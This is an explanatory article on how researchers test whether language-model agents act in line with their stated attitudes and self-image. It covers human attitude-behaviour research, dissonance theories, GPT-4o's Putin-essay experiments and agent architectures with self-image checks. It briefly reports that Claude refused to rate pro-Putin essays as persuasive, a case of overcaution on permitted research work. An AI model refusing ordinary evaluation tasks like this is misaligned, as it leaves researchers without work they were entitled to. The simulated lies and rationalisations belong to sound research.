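# Do language-model agents act in line with their stated attitudes and self-image, and how is this tested?

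## What is compared, and how a language-model agent is built

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The program runs the model in a loop that lets it observe a situation, keep a record of past events and act, often in the role of a person. Among other purposes, researchers use agents in place of human participants in simulated studies, which raises the question of how closely agents resemble people. They may resemble people in their consistency. People tend to bring their opinions, self-image and behavior into line with one another, though imperfectly. Psychologists have measured this tendency since the 1930s, and many current tests of agents adapt their methods.

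For example, a researcher might give an agent a prompt (the text the model receives) that describes it as an honest person. The researcher asks how much it values honesty, from 1 to 10, and it answers 9. The agent then works through a dull simulated task, after which a simulated experimenter offers it five dollars to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable, and it does so. The 9 is an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. "I am an honest person" belongs to the agent's self-image, which psychologists call the self-concept. The message to the next participant is behaviour. It is also text, but the simulation treats it as an act with consequences. Calling the message a lie is shorthand for saying that it contradicts the agent's own record of the task.

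The agent's opinion of the task is another attitude, and the lie conflicts with both that opinion and the 9. Whether the agent is "consistent" depends on which of these a researcher compares.

### Four kinds of consistency

The simplest check is repeatability. A researcher asks the honesty question again, in a fresh run or later in the same one, and sees whether the model answers 9 again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 9 on one run and a 6 on the next.

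A different check compares an agent's self-reports with each other. A self-report is any answer the agent gives about its own attitudes, traits or habits. For example, an agent that rates honesty highly but agrees that small lies are fine whenever they are useful has given conflicting self-reports. Consistent self-reports don't necessarily mean that the agent will act in line with them, since a model may have learned from human writing which questionnaire answers go together.

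When most people call someone consistent, they mean that the person's behaviour agrees with their self-report. Comparing one agent's self-report with one lie shows only whether the two agree. To measure a correlation, a researcher needs many agents that rate their own honesty differently, and checks whether those with higher ratings lie less often. The two measures can give different results. If every agent says it will lie twice in ten chances and every agent lies eight times, agreement is poor, but no correlation can be calculated because the agents don't differ from one another.

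LaPiere's 1934 study shows this kind of mismatch in people. He travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service in virtually every hotel and restaurant. When he later wrote to each establishment to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests, almost all that replied said no. In the handbook chapter *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues report Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. Something similar can happen with agents when the questionnaire and the task use different prompts.

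The last comparison is between an agent's attitude before and after an act that conflicts with it. The researcher has the agent rate the dull task before and after the lie and checks whether the rating rises. In this design, which psychologists call induced compliance, someone is led to argue for a view they do not hold, and the researcher then measures their attitude. A changed answer counts as consistency here because the attitude has moved towards the act. An agent with perfect repeatability would show no such change. Two studies can therefore both report that agents are "consistent" based on opposite results.

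### How consistent people are

People often don't act in line with their stated attitudes, so human consistency is a modest standard for language-model agents. In 1937 Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then gave them several chances to cheat by letting them score their own tests. Ajzen and colleagues recount that the attitudes had virtually no correlation with the cheating. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with observed behaviour. Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969, found correlations "rarely above .30" and often near zero, and doubted that people had stable underlying attitudes at all.

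A correlation of 0 means that the attitude does not help predict the act, and 1 means that it predicts the act perfectly. If half of a group holds a favourable attitude and half of the group performs the act, a correlation of .40 means that 70% of those with a favourable attitude perform the act, compared with 30% of the others.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found higher figures than Wicker's. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies, and *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) covered only attitudes that people had just formed towards unfamiliar things. Ajzen and colleagues report three more, by Kim and Hunter (1993), Eckes and Six (1994) and Oswald and colleagues (2013).

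| Meta-analysis | What it covered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Hunter | Attitudes and behaviour across topics | .47; .79 after correction for measurement error and for scales cut into two categories |
| Eckes and Six | The same question, with many more studies | .39; .49 after correction for measurement error |
| Kraus | 88 studies of attitudes and future behaviour | .38 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 797 studies | .41 at average social pressure and difficulty |
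| Glasman and Albarracín | Newly formed attitudes; 128 conditions, 4,598 people | .51 or .52, depending on the statistical model |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity, openly stated attitudes | .19, not statistically significant |

(For Kraus and for Wallace, Ajzen and colleagues give an unweighted .36.)

Much of the variation in how well attitudes predict behaviour comes from which attitudes and behaviours researchers compare. The studies that Wicker reviewed mostly tried to predict one arbitrary act from a broad attitude, such as a view of an ethnic group. Ajzen and colleagues argue that the measures of attitude and behaviour have to match in action, target, context and time, which they call the principle of compatibility. For example, women's attitudes late in pregnancy to breast feeding versus bottle feeding correlated .67 with how they fed their babies over the first six weeks.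 Broad attitudes also predict behaviour well when the behaviour is equally broad. In a 1974 study of religiosity, general attitudes to religion predicted most single acts poorly but correlated between .61 and .71 with a total over 100 religious behaviours.

In the five-dollar example, the attitude and the behaviour are badly matched. The agent's rating of 9 concerns honesty in general, but the behaviour is one white lie to one stranger. A correlation of .15 across a thousand such agents would be roughly what Corey and Wicker found in people. A fairer test would ask the agents how they feel about telling this particular lie for this sum, or count their lies across many different situations.

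The corrected figures in the table bring in repeatability. When either measure is noisy, the observed correlation falls short of the true one, by a standard formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the attitude measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability, meaning how consistently a measure gives the same result, runs from 0 to 1. If the honesty rating has a reliability of .8 and a single act has one of .5, the two would correlate at only about .63 even if an agent's conduct followed its attitude exactly. When a study reports a weak link between what agents say and what they do but doesn't report the reliability of each measure, readers can't tell whether the link or the measurement is weak.

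The figure of about .5 from Glasman and Albarracín is arguably the nearest human comparison for an agent, whose attitudes are also newly acquired. But the circumstances favoured a strong link between attitude and behaviour. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories, mostly with students, and in 44% of the conditions the researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude. The link was stronger when people had direct experience of what they were judging and when they had reported their attitude more than once.

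### Three theories of attitude change

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He defined two thoughts as dissonant if the opposite of one would follow from the other. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, cite his example of a person who stands in the rain but can see no sign of getting wet. Festinger counted this as dissonance even though it has no bearing on the person's character. Dissonance is uncomfortable, and people reduce it by changing one of the thoughts. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the size of the dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the dissonances involving a given thought and C is the sum of the consonances, including any rewards or pressures that explain the act. With made-up weights, if D is 4 and C is 1 for a five-dollar payment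 and 12 for a two-hundred-dollar payment, the ratio is .80 for the smaller payment and .25 for the larger. Surprisingly, the smaller payment should therefore do more to make the task seem enjoyable in retrospect.

Elliot Aronson narrowed the theory in the late 1960s. In his version, self-consistency theory, the conflict matters when it threatens a person's image of themselves as moral and competent. Greenwald and Ronis illustrate the change with two pairs of thoughts. In the original theory, "I believe X" conflicts with "I agreed to advocate not-X", whereas in the later, self-centred versions "I caused this bad consequence" conflicts with "I am a good person who does not do such things". They suggest that the later theory might be different enough to count as a separate one, closer to older ideas about the defence of self-esteem. In *Self-consistency for low self-esteem in dissonance processes*,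 Stone points out that self-consistency theory implies people with low self-esteem should feel less dissonance, because someone who expects to behave badly has little to explain after a lie. Stone and Cooper add in *A Self-Standards Model of Cognitive Dissonance* that people judge their behaviour against some standard, so a prediction has to specify which one.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. Where internal cues are weak or ambiguous, Bem wrote in 1972, a person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". An observer who sees someone praise a task for five dollars may conclude that the speaker liked it, since so little money hardly explains the praise, whereas two hundred dollars would. Bem therefore makes the same prediction as Festinger, but without assuming any uncomfortable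 inner conflict.

The theories make different predictions in two other cases. In the first, people begin by writing about a value that matters to them. Aronson would expect this to shore up their self-image and weaken the effect, while Festinger and Bem would expect no change. In the second, people know that something unpleasant is coming but have not yet acted. Festinger and Aronson would expect some rationalising in advance, but Bem would not, because people have no behaviour yet from which to infer their attitudes. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use both cases to tell apart agents that they built on the three theories.

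In another test that seemed decisive in the early 1970s, experimenters reminded people of their original attitude around the time they wrote an essay against it. Dissonance theory seemed to predict more attitude change after a reminder, because the conflict is plainer, and self-perception theory less, because people with a clear internal cue don't need to infer their attitude. *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) showed that either prediction can be reversed. Under dissonance theory, a reminder may commit people to the old attitude, so that it resists change, as dissonance theorists had themselves argued. Under self-perception theory, a reminder may make the essay seem stronger evidence of a new attitude, just as an observer who sees a priest known for opposing abortion legislation carrying a sign in favour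 of abortion may credit him with an especially strong conviction. Attitude change alone will therefore rarely show which mechanism produced it, in people or in agents.

Greenwald also argued that even when dissonance is present, the theory does not determine which thought will change. In an example from Matyas and colleagues, a simulated participant named Priya finds a peg-turning task boring but has agreed to praise it for $5. Her program detects the conflict, generates three ways to resolve it and chooses one, the thought that $5 is reasonable for a quick favour. Her opinion of the task need not change, so a researcher who measured only that opinion could miss the adjustment.

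### How an agent is assembled

A language-model agent is built around a model that continues text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. It can use only a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. Anything that looks like a lasting character must therefore come from the model's training, which is the same for every agent built on it, or from text that the surrounding program supplies.

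The simplest such text is a persona description, which gives the model a character to play, with a name, an age and perhaps a line such as "you are an honest person". In a longer simulation, the agent also needs a past. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulated a small town of 25 agents, each with a memory stream, a dated list in plain English of what it had observed and thought. The list soon grew too long to be useful in full, so the program scored the entries for recency, importance and relevance to the present moment, and copied the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. The program also periodically had the model draw general conclusions from recent entries and added these "reflections" to the list, so an agent could acquire a self-image that nobody had written for it.

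Matyas and colleagues work with Concordia, a software library for simulations of a similar kind, and with Google's model Gemma 3. Their program rebuilds the prompt at every step, and each step stands for two minutes of the character's life:

1. The program opens the prompt with fixed instructions to play the character as accurately as possible.
2. The model summarises the character's current situation from the stored memories.
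3. In agents based on Festinger or Aronson, the model names three topics on which the character probably has attitudes. The program fetches related memories, and the model writes out an attitude to each. A similar step produces beliefs, and a conflict detector then looks for contradictions.
4. The program adds a question about what the character would do for the next two minutes, and the model's continuation becomes the attempted action.
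5. A "game master", a further component named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides what comes of the action. The program stores the outcome as a new memory, and the cycle starts again.

The "memory", "attitude" and "self-image" of a language-model agent are passages of text in its context window. An agent cannot detect that an action conflicts with its stated honesty if the line about honesty is missing from the prompt at that step. Researchers can also edit an agent's past in ways that psychologists cannot edit a person's. Matyas and colleagues asked their agents survey questions at every step but kept the questions out of memory, so that answering once could not affect the next answer. In people, repeatedly reporting an attitude is one of the things that bring attitude and behaviour closer together.

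A program can also set an agent's behaviour. Matyas and colleagues' program wrote into Priya's memory that she had agreed to praise the task for $5 and considered this a small amount of money, so she never decided whether to lie. The instructions for resolving the conflict stated that people typically rationalise what they have done and seldom reverse it. Matyas and colleagues are open about this, since they aim to turn verbal theories into procedures that run. Their result can show that a procedure is sufficient to produce the human pattern, but not that a language model has the tendency without this setup.

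A prompt artefact is a result that comes from the wording, order or format of a prompt but that a researcher credits to the agent's attitudes or reasoning. The usual test is to reword the prompt or shuffle the answer options and see whether the effect remains. Researchers sometimes leave the scoring to a judge model, a second language model that rates an agent's output by written instructions, for instance on whether a lie was out of character. The judge's ratings also depend on a prompt, so they need the same rewording test and a comparison with human readers' ratings.

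## GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. The model had no persona description and no memory beyond the conversation. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked it to rate him. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued, and moved further when the prompt had offered it a choice of essay. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had developed a functional analogue of the human sense of self. They used the term "cognitive consistency" in their January 2025 preprint, but "cognitive dissonance" in the title of the version published in the journal PNAS.

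Other researchers have reproduced the movement towards the essay without difficulty. The claim about a self rests on the smaller, additional effect of choice.

### Writing an essay, then rating Putin

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations in ChatGPT's web interface in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off. In the opening prompt, the researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words casting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o it could "freely choose" which, but added that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. They said they needed more positive essays in 50 conversations and more negative ones in another 50. In the remaining 50, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve), which gave the researchers a baseline for how it rated Putin when it had not just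 written about him.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, not based on the essay. It rated from 1 to 7 how good a leader he was, how good he was for Russia, how effective his economic policies had been, and how visionary or short-sighted he was. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

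Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the essay because the model might infer from a request for a pro-Putin essay that the user liked Putin, and answer accordingly. They had noticed that GPT-4o rates Putin higher later in a conversation if the user has called him underrated. The instruction may reduce this problem, but the request and the essay both remain in the context window.

GPT-4o's average rating of Putin's leadership was 4.7 after a positive essay, 3.9 after the neutral one and 3.2 after a negative one. Its average ratings of his effect on Russia were 4.6, 3.0 and 2.4. For the main analysis, Lehr and colleagues combined the answers to all four questions into one score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the conversations. The average scores were 1.04, 0.00 and −1.03.

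Lehr and colleagues also reported Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It was 2.16 for positive versus neutral essays, 1.80 for negative versus neutral, and 3.78 for positive versus negative. They point out that these values are far larger than those in human experiments.

This comparison is misleading because the spread in ratings has different sources in the two cases. People already differ in their opinions of Putin before the experiment, which makes the spread large and *d* small. The conversations with GPT-4o all use much the same model and prompt, so their spread comes largely from the random choice of words. In one pilot study, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o how good Putin was for Russia. Without a choice of essay, the average ratings after positive and negative essays were 2.4 points apart (*d* = 5.9). With a choice, they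 were 2.9 points apart (*d* = 18.8). The gap was only about a fifth larger, but *d* more than tripled, mainly because the ratings in the choice conditions hardly varied. Differences in scale points are therefore a better guide to how much GPT-4o's ratings changed.

### What free choice added

In Festinger's theory, an order, like a large payment, gives people a reason for what they did, so they have less need to change their attitude than people who believe they volunteered.

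Lehr and colleagues did not expect GPT-4o to make this distinction. A model that predicts text might well continue in the tone of the essay it had just written, which they called a "context window effect". They reasoned that this effect would be equally strong whether or not the prompt offered a choice. Study 2 tested this with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the Study 1 prompts. The other half used prompts that stated that GPT-4o "must" write a particular essay and ended with a demand such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin".

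| Essay | Average score, no choice | Average score, choice | Shift from neutral, no choice | Shift from neutral, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.946 | +1.236 |
| Neutral | −0.100 | 0.005 | | |
| Negative | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.813 | −1.086 |

The shift for a positive essay without choice is 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946, and the other shifts are calculated the same way. This is 77% of the shift with choice (0.946 / 1.236). For negative essays, the figure is 75% (0.813 / 1.086). So about three quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o was not given a choice. Choice added 0.290 in the positive direction and 0.273 in the negative, both statistically significant (*P* < .001 and *P* = .005).

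The shifts below give the size of this effect on individual questions, using the original seven-point scale. Each shift is again the difference from the neutral essay in the same choice condition.

| Question | Rating after neutral essay (no choice / choice) | Positive essay: no choice | Positive essay: choice | Negative essay: no choice | Negative essay: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.72 / 3.83 | +0.51 | +0.72 | −0.48 | −0.74 |
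| Good or bad for Russia | 2.86 / 2.85 | +0.96 | +1.52 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| Economic policies | 4.33 / 4.35 | +0.81 | +0.82 | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| Visionary or short-sighted | 5.11 / 5.18 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Average of the four | | +0.59 | +0.79 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

On average, choice added 0.20 of a point after a positive essay and 0.15 after a negative one. The difference was significant in both directions only for Putin's overall leadership. For his effect on Russia it was significant only after positive essays, for his economic policies only after negative ones, and for his vision after neither.

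A dissonance account has a further problem, since it requires a conflict between the essay and what the writer already thought. After the neutral essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's effect on Russia at about 2.9, already on the unfavourable side of the scale. An essay calling him a bad leader agrees with that view, yet the rating after it was still more than half a point lower. Bem's self-perception theory explains this better because it requires no conflict. So does the simple suggestion that the essay's tone influences the ratings.

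### Could the essays or the wording explain the effect of choice?

GPT-4o might have written better essays when the prompt offered a choice, and then been swayed more by its own arguments. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the writer seemed to think of his leadership, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. They had meant to ask about persuasiveness, but in a trial run Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive.

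Claude's ratings of the essays differed only slightly between the choice conditions. Controlling for them reduced the effect of choice on the gap between positive and negative essays from 0.563 to 0.528. When GPT-4o had a choice, its negative essays were, if anything, a little less hostile to Putin, yet it rated him lower afterwards. This is good evidence against harsher essays having caused the lower ratings. However, the check is rather coarse, because average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, which leaves little room to detect differences in quality. A stricter test would put the same essay after both versions of the prompt.

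The prompts are a more serious difficulty because they differ in several ways besides the choice, although Lehr and colleagues describe them as otherwise identical. In the version with a choice, the researchers mention the essays they already have and describe both options. In the other, they say "must" and "insist". A reader of the second version would discount the essay as evidence of its writer's opinion. A model trained on human writing may have learned to continue the text accordingly, with a more moderate rating after a forced essay. This explanation is conjecture, but it requires the model only to judge the writer as Bem's outside observer would. People also consider whether strangers and characters in novels acted freely, so Lehr and colleagues seem too quick to infer from sensitivity to choice that the model uses a self as a point of reference.

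Their last pilot study used OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call the model, with about 20 conversations per condition. For the no-choice condition, the researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, as usual, or told it that it had been randomly assigned to write one. Choice widened the gap between positive and negative essays by 0.91 compared with the order, and by 0.52 compared with random assignment. Some of the apparent effect of choice may therefore come from the forceful command, though the samples are too small for a firm conclusion.

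In a branch of the same pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4o after the essay to confirm that it had or had not chosen freely. It often answered that it had had no choice, even when the prompt had offered one. Lehr and colleagues concede that this was partly correct and therefore regard the data from this branch as less meaningful. Yet offering a choice still widened the gap by 0.94 compared with the order and by 0.71 compared with random assignment, at least as much as in the branch without the question. In a human experiment, psychologists would worry if participants who denied having a choice still showed the effect of choice. The result also fits poorly with Banaji's statement in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) that the shift was larger when GPT "believed that it had written the essay by freely choosing it". The experiment varied what the prompt offered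 and did not measure any such belief.

The other pilots make the effect of choice look fragile, and Lehr and colleagues write that it requires "some experimental finesse to elicit". Essays shifted the ratings in all 12 pilots, but in the first two, choice increased the shift only after negative essays. The next two, about Putin's leadership style and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, were inconclusive, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. They then tried the question about having chosen freely in five small pilots, and the effect returned in most of them, though again not for leadership style. Finally, they compared versions with and without the instruction to ignore the essay. The effect of choice was clearer with the instruction, so they used it in the main studies.

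Lehr and colleagues disclosed all of this, and they preregistered their main studies, recording their plan in advance. Study 2 confirms that the effect exists for that prompt and that version of GPT-4o. But they picked the prompt partly because it showed the effect clearly, so the size of the effect may be different with other wordings.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to PNAS, reject both halves of the claim. They object that a "context window effect" is not an alternative to other explanations, because a prompt can only affect a language model through the context window, which contains the words "freely choose" as well as the essay. Models also react to arbitrary changes in the wording and format of prompts, and those reactions can be explained without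 assuming that the model has a self.

This seems right as a point about explanation, though it partly misses what Lehr and colleagues were testing. They used "context window effect" more narrowly, to mean the spread of a positive or negative tone from the essay to the ratings. An effect of choice is evidence that tone alone doesn't explain the ratings, but it doesn't favour a self as the explanation over the many other things a model could have picked up from the prompt.

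Cummins and colleagues also argue that dissonance should arise from one's own act, so it requires the model to distinguish its own essay from one that the user supplies. They repeated Study 1 three times, each time varying whether the essay was positive or negative and whether GPT-4o wrote it or the user's message contained it. They ran one repetition in the chat interface, one through the API, and one with the whole exchange in a single block of text, with tags to show whether the user or the model had written each part. In all three, the ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position, whoever had written it.

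The result removes most of the support that Study 1 gave to a dissonance account. If GPT-4o rates Putin more highly after a user pastes in praise of him, the same shift after its own praise is not evidence of inner conflict. However, Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not challenge the extra 0.290 and 0.273 observed in Study 2. Only their general argument about context bears on how to interpret those figures.

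Even on authorship, their evidence shows that GPT-4o's ratings can move when it hasn't written an essay, but not that writing one adds nothing. Testing that would mean comparing how far the ratings move when GPT-4o writes an essay and when it reads one supplied by the user. The ratings could also move for different reasons in the two cases. A user who supplies a pro-Putin essay may appear to support Putin, and GPT-4o might be deferring to that. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's essay, and psychologists don't take this as evidence that writing one's own has no further effect.

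In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had never attributed sentience to GPT-4o and had presented its behaviour as mimicry of human dissonance. The original paper supports them, since in it they deny that their results indicate consciousness or free will and say they cannot tell how closely the behaviour reflects the mechanisms in people. Their reply also includes new data that they believe invalidate the evidence in the letter.

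Both sides accept that the ratings follow the essay and that this doesn't require inner experience. They disagree about whether "dissonance" and "selfhood" are useful names for a pattern in the output. One experiment could do much to settle this. Through the API, a researcher can insert the same essay into every conversation, label it as the user's or the model's, and either offer a choice or give an order before it. If dissonance is a good description, choice should affect the ratings much more when the essay is labelled as the model's than when it is labelled as the user's. If choice has the same effect under both labels, that effect has nothing to do with the model's own act.

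### The same experiment with people

Lehr and colleagues took their wording from research on people. In one such study, *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, students who had come for cognitive tests agreed to help with a university survey. The experimenters told them that enough participants had already argued against a proposition and asked them to "freely write an essay in favor" of it. All the students agreed. Experimenters rely on this because they want people to feel free and still do as requested.

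The classic result is less secure than it was when textbooks adopted it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an experiment by Croyle and Cooper with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Participants wrote either an essay against their own view, with high or low freedom of choice, or a neutral essay with high freedom of choice. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the two groups that wrote against their own view, but both groups differed from the neutral-essay group. The pattern held when Vaidis and colleagues changed which participants they excluded and how they assessed attitudes, and it was robust to differences between laboratories.

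The matching attitudes in the two groups count against dissonance theory only if the high-choice group really felt freer than the low-choice group, which is disputed. Participants in both groups have volunteered for a study and can normally leave, and those given a "choice" face a polite request that almost nobody turns down. If the two groups felt about equally free, the replication was a weak test of the theory. Pauer, Linne and Erb discussed this issue in the same journal in 2024, in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, which Lehr and colleagues cite.

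Whatever the reason, an instruction that stressed choice made no detectable difference to people's attitudes, whereas a similar instruction did change GPT-4o's ratings. People come to the laboratory with their own sense of whether they can refuse, but GPT-4o has only the prompt and its training to go on, so for GPT-4o the two conditions differ only in wording.

The human result also affects how Study 2 should be interpreted. Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's large shift without choice as atypical of people, and suggest that a second mechanism, such as the context window effect, might be responsible. But in the 39-laboratory experiment, the largest of its kind, the attitudes of the 4,898 participants also shifted toward the essay about equally with high and low choice. The larger part of GPT-4o's shift, which occurs even without choice, therefore has a human counterpart. The argument for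 a self depends on the smaller, additional shift that occurs with choice, which fits the textbook account of people better than it fits the results of this experiment.

No experiment has settled why GPT-4o follows the textbook pattern. Greater precision probably does not fully explain it. If we assume that people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's extra 0.2 of a point would be a *d* of about 0.13. A study with some 1,600 people per condition should usually detect an effect of that size.

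GPT-4o may instead have learned the effect from descriptions of it. Its training text very likely included many accounts of dissonance experiments, most of them written before the 2024 replication, and the prompts used stock phrases from those experiments. By continuing the text in a familiar way, GPT-4o could have produced the answers that participants give in textbook accounts. Lehr and colleagues also conclude that the tendency must somehow be embedded in language, but they mean deeper patterns of human thought. The forceful wording of the order could also explain the effect, and the pilot with random assignment gives this explanation some support. Both explanations seem more likely than a drive towards consistency that is stronger in GPT-4o than in people. A researcher could separate the two by describing the choice in words that no dissonance experiment has used and making the two prompts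 equally polite.

### Later tests under the name of dissonance

No one seems to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. This gap matters because Lehr and colleagues suspected that an update had changed the effect within GPT-4o itself. The later studies use the word "dissonance" for other things, except for the work by Matyas and colleagues, whose agents have the theories built in.

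Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, looked for contradictions and the justifications that accompany them. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios designed to provoke conflicting statements, and a smaller version of it expanded them into 200 variations. Three models responded to these, and a judge model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored each response on contradiction (0 to 4), internal consistency (0 to 2), complexity of rationalisation (0 to 3) and sensitivity to context (0 to 2). Kundu and Goswami used the combined scores to rate each response as low, moderate or high in dissonance. Dissonance was rated low in 86% of responses from DeepSeek V3, 79.5% from Mixtral 8x22B and 59.5% from Llama 3.3 70B.

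These percentages are hard to interpret because the four scales run in different directions. Kundu and Goswami define more contradiction as a sign of more dissonance and more internal consistency as a sign of less, yet they treat a higher total as more dissonance. A model can also raise its total by explaining itself at length, since rationalisation accounts for 2.4 of DeepSeek's average total of 3.6 out of 11. DeepSeek averaged 0.05 out of 2 for internal consistency, which would mean almost complete incoherence, but only 0.7 out of 4 for contradiction. Perhaps the judge model applied the consistency scale backwards. The models never wrote an essay and then rated its subject, so the study cannot show whether their attitudes follow their actions.

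Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, used "dissonance" for what happens when a model is given evidence against its answer. She presented four models with 12 health claims, some well established, some uncertain and some false, and varied both the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. Some models gave way much more readily than others, but none moved much on claims that were clearly false. The study tested persuasion by an outside source, so it is closer to Cummins and colleagues' pasted essays than to induced compliance. Still, it suggests a limit to what we can conclude from the Putin essays. Whether a leader is "somewhat bad" or "slightly bad" has no agreed answer, which may be partly why an essay moved GPT-4o's rating so easily. A replication on newer models could include some questions that the model initially answers firmly.

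## How an agent with memories is checked against its own self-image

GPT-4o had no past or character when it wrote about Putin, so Lehr and colleagues had to infer any inner conflict from its ratings. In the agents that Matyas and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, with collaborators in Toronto and at Caltech, the program has the model look for contradictions at every step and write down what it finds. A researcher can then read its conclusion and the material it was based on. In one of the published transcripts, the model reports a conflict with a self-image that the agent doesn't have.

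Every step uses the same model, a small version of Google's Gemma 2 from 2024 with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It writes the agent's memories, chooses its actions and checks them for conflicts.

### From life memories to attitudes

These agents use a software library called Concordia. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, which is built around interchangeable components. A component puts one or more questions to the model and adds the answers to the prompt that produces the agent's next action. By swapping components, Matyas and colleagues could turn the same model into an agent based on the theories of Festinger, Aronson or Bem.

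Each agent starts with a generation and a random score on each of the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure. The model uses these to write formative memories, and the program then discards the scores. An agent named Elodie has seven such memories. At six she forgot the words of a song she had practised for her family, at nine she won a regional spelling bee, and at 21 she received a disappointing review from a professor. A few later entries record that she lives in a town called Riverbend and has signed up for a research study. The list doesn't describe her self-image, so the model has to infer it from these memories and whatever happens to her afterwards.

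Each step begins with a summary of the agent's situation that leaves out character traits, as required by the prompt. The agent then forms attitudes, each based on three retrieved memories, and the program keeps these attitudes in a separate store. When a topic comes up again, the program adds the earlier attitude to the prompt as a starting point, which gives the agent some stability between steps.

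The prompt for an attitude calls for a "clear, definitive statement", even when the memories contain little evidence for one. Nigel, another agent, is drinking tea in a coffee shop. His relevant memories are that he knocked over a teapot at a formal family gathering when he was six, that he is having a quiet afternoon with a cup of tea, and that the tea has gone lukewarm. The model describes him as "acutely sensitive" to the state of his tea and its correct handling. A real person with this history might have no opinion on the matter. Firm attitudes are also easier to contradict than vague ones, so they give the conflict detector more potential conflicts to find.

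Beliefs come from a similar procedure, limited to the people, objects and tasks the agent is dealing with at that moment. An agent named Jin, for example, knows that they agreed to take part in the study by signing the consent forms. The instructions forbid broad statements about the self, giving "is an honest person" as an example. Self-image therefore needs a separate step, which only the version based on Aronson includes before looking for conflicts.

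### The self-image check

In the Aronson version, the check has up to seven steps:

1. The model reads the agent's whole memory stream and states in one sentence the standards by which the agent judges its own worth. The prompt suggests being smart, moral or hardworking as examples.
2. The program adds a fixed sentence, the same for every agent, which states that the agent "strives to maintain a positive, competent, and moral sense of self".
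3. The program puts this text together with the situation summary, the current attitudes and beliefs, and the memories of the last 15 minutes. It asks whether anything in them conflicts with the agent's important self-concepts, and in particular whether the agent has acted in a way that can be seen as "objectively irrational, incompetent, or immoral". The model is to disregard passing moods and anything with an external justification. It answers in one or two sentences, naming the act, the self-concept and the degree of conflict, or else writes "No conflicts".
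4. If there is a conflict, the model searches the last hour of memories for self-affirmation, meaning time that the agent spent reflecting on a personal value unrelated to the conflict.
5. The model then decides whether the conflict still threatens the agent's self-image. If recent self-affirmation has removed the threat, it writes a thought that accepts both the act and the agent's attitudes, and the check ends.
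6. Otherwise, the model proposes three ways to resolve the conflict, by changing a belief, an attitude or a plan. It picks one, with a reminder in the prompt that people tend to rationalise their past actions rather than admit they were wrong.
7. The model restates its choice as a new belief, attitude or plan. The program stores this in memory as a thought and adds it to the prompt for the next action.

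If the model finds no conflict in step 3, the program adds only the words "Nothing notable" to the prompt. The thought in step 7 has more lasting effects, because the program may retrieve it like any other memory when the model later writes the agent's attitudes, even if the thought is a rationalisation.

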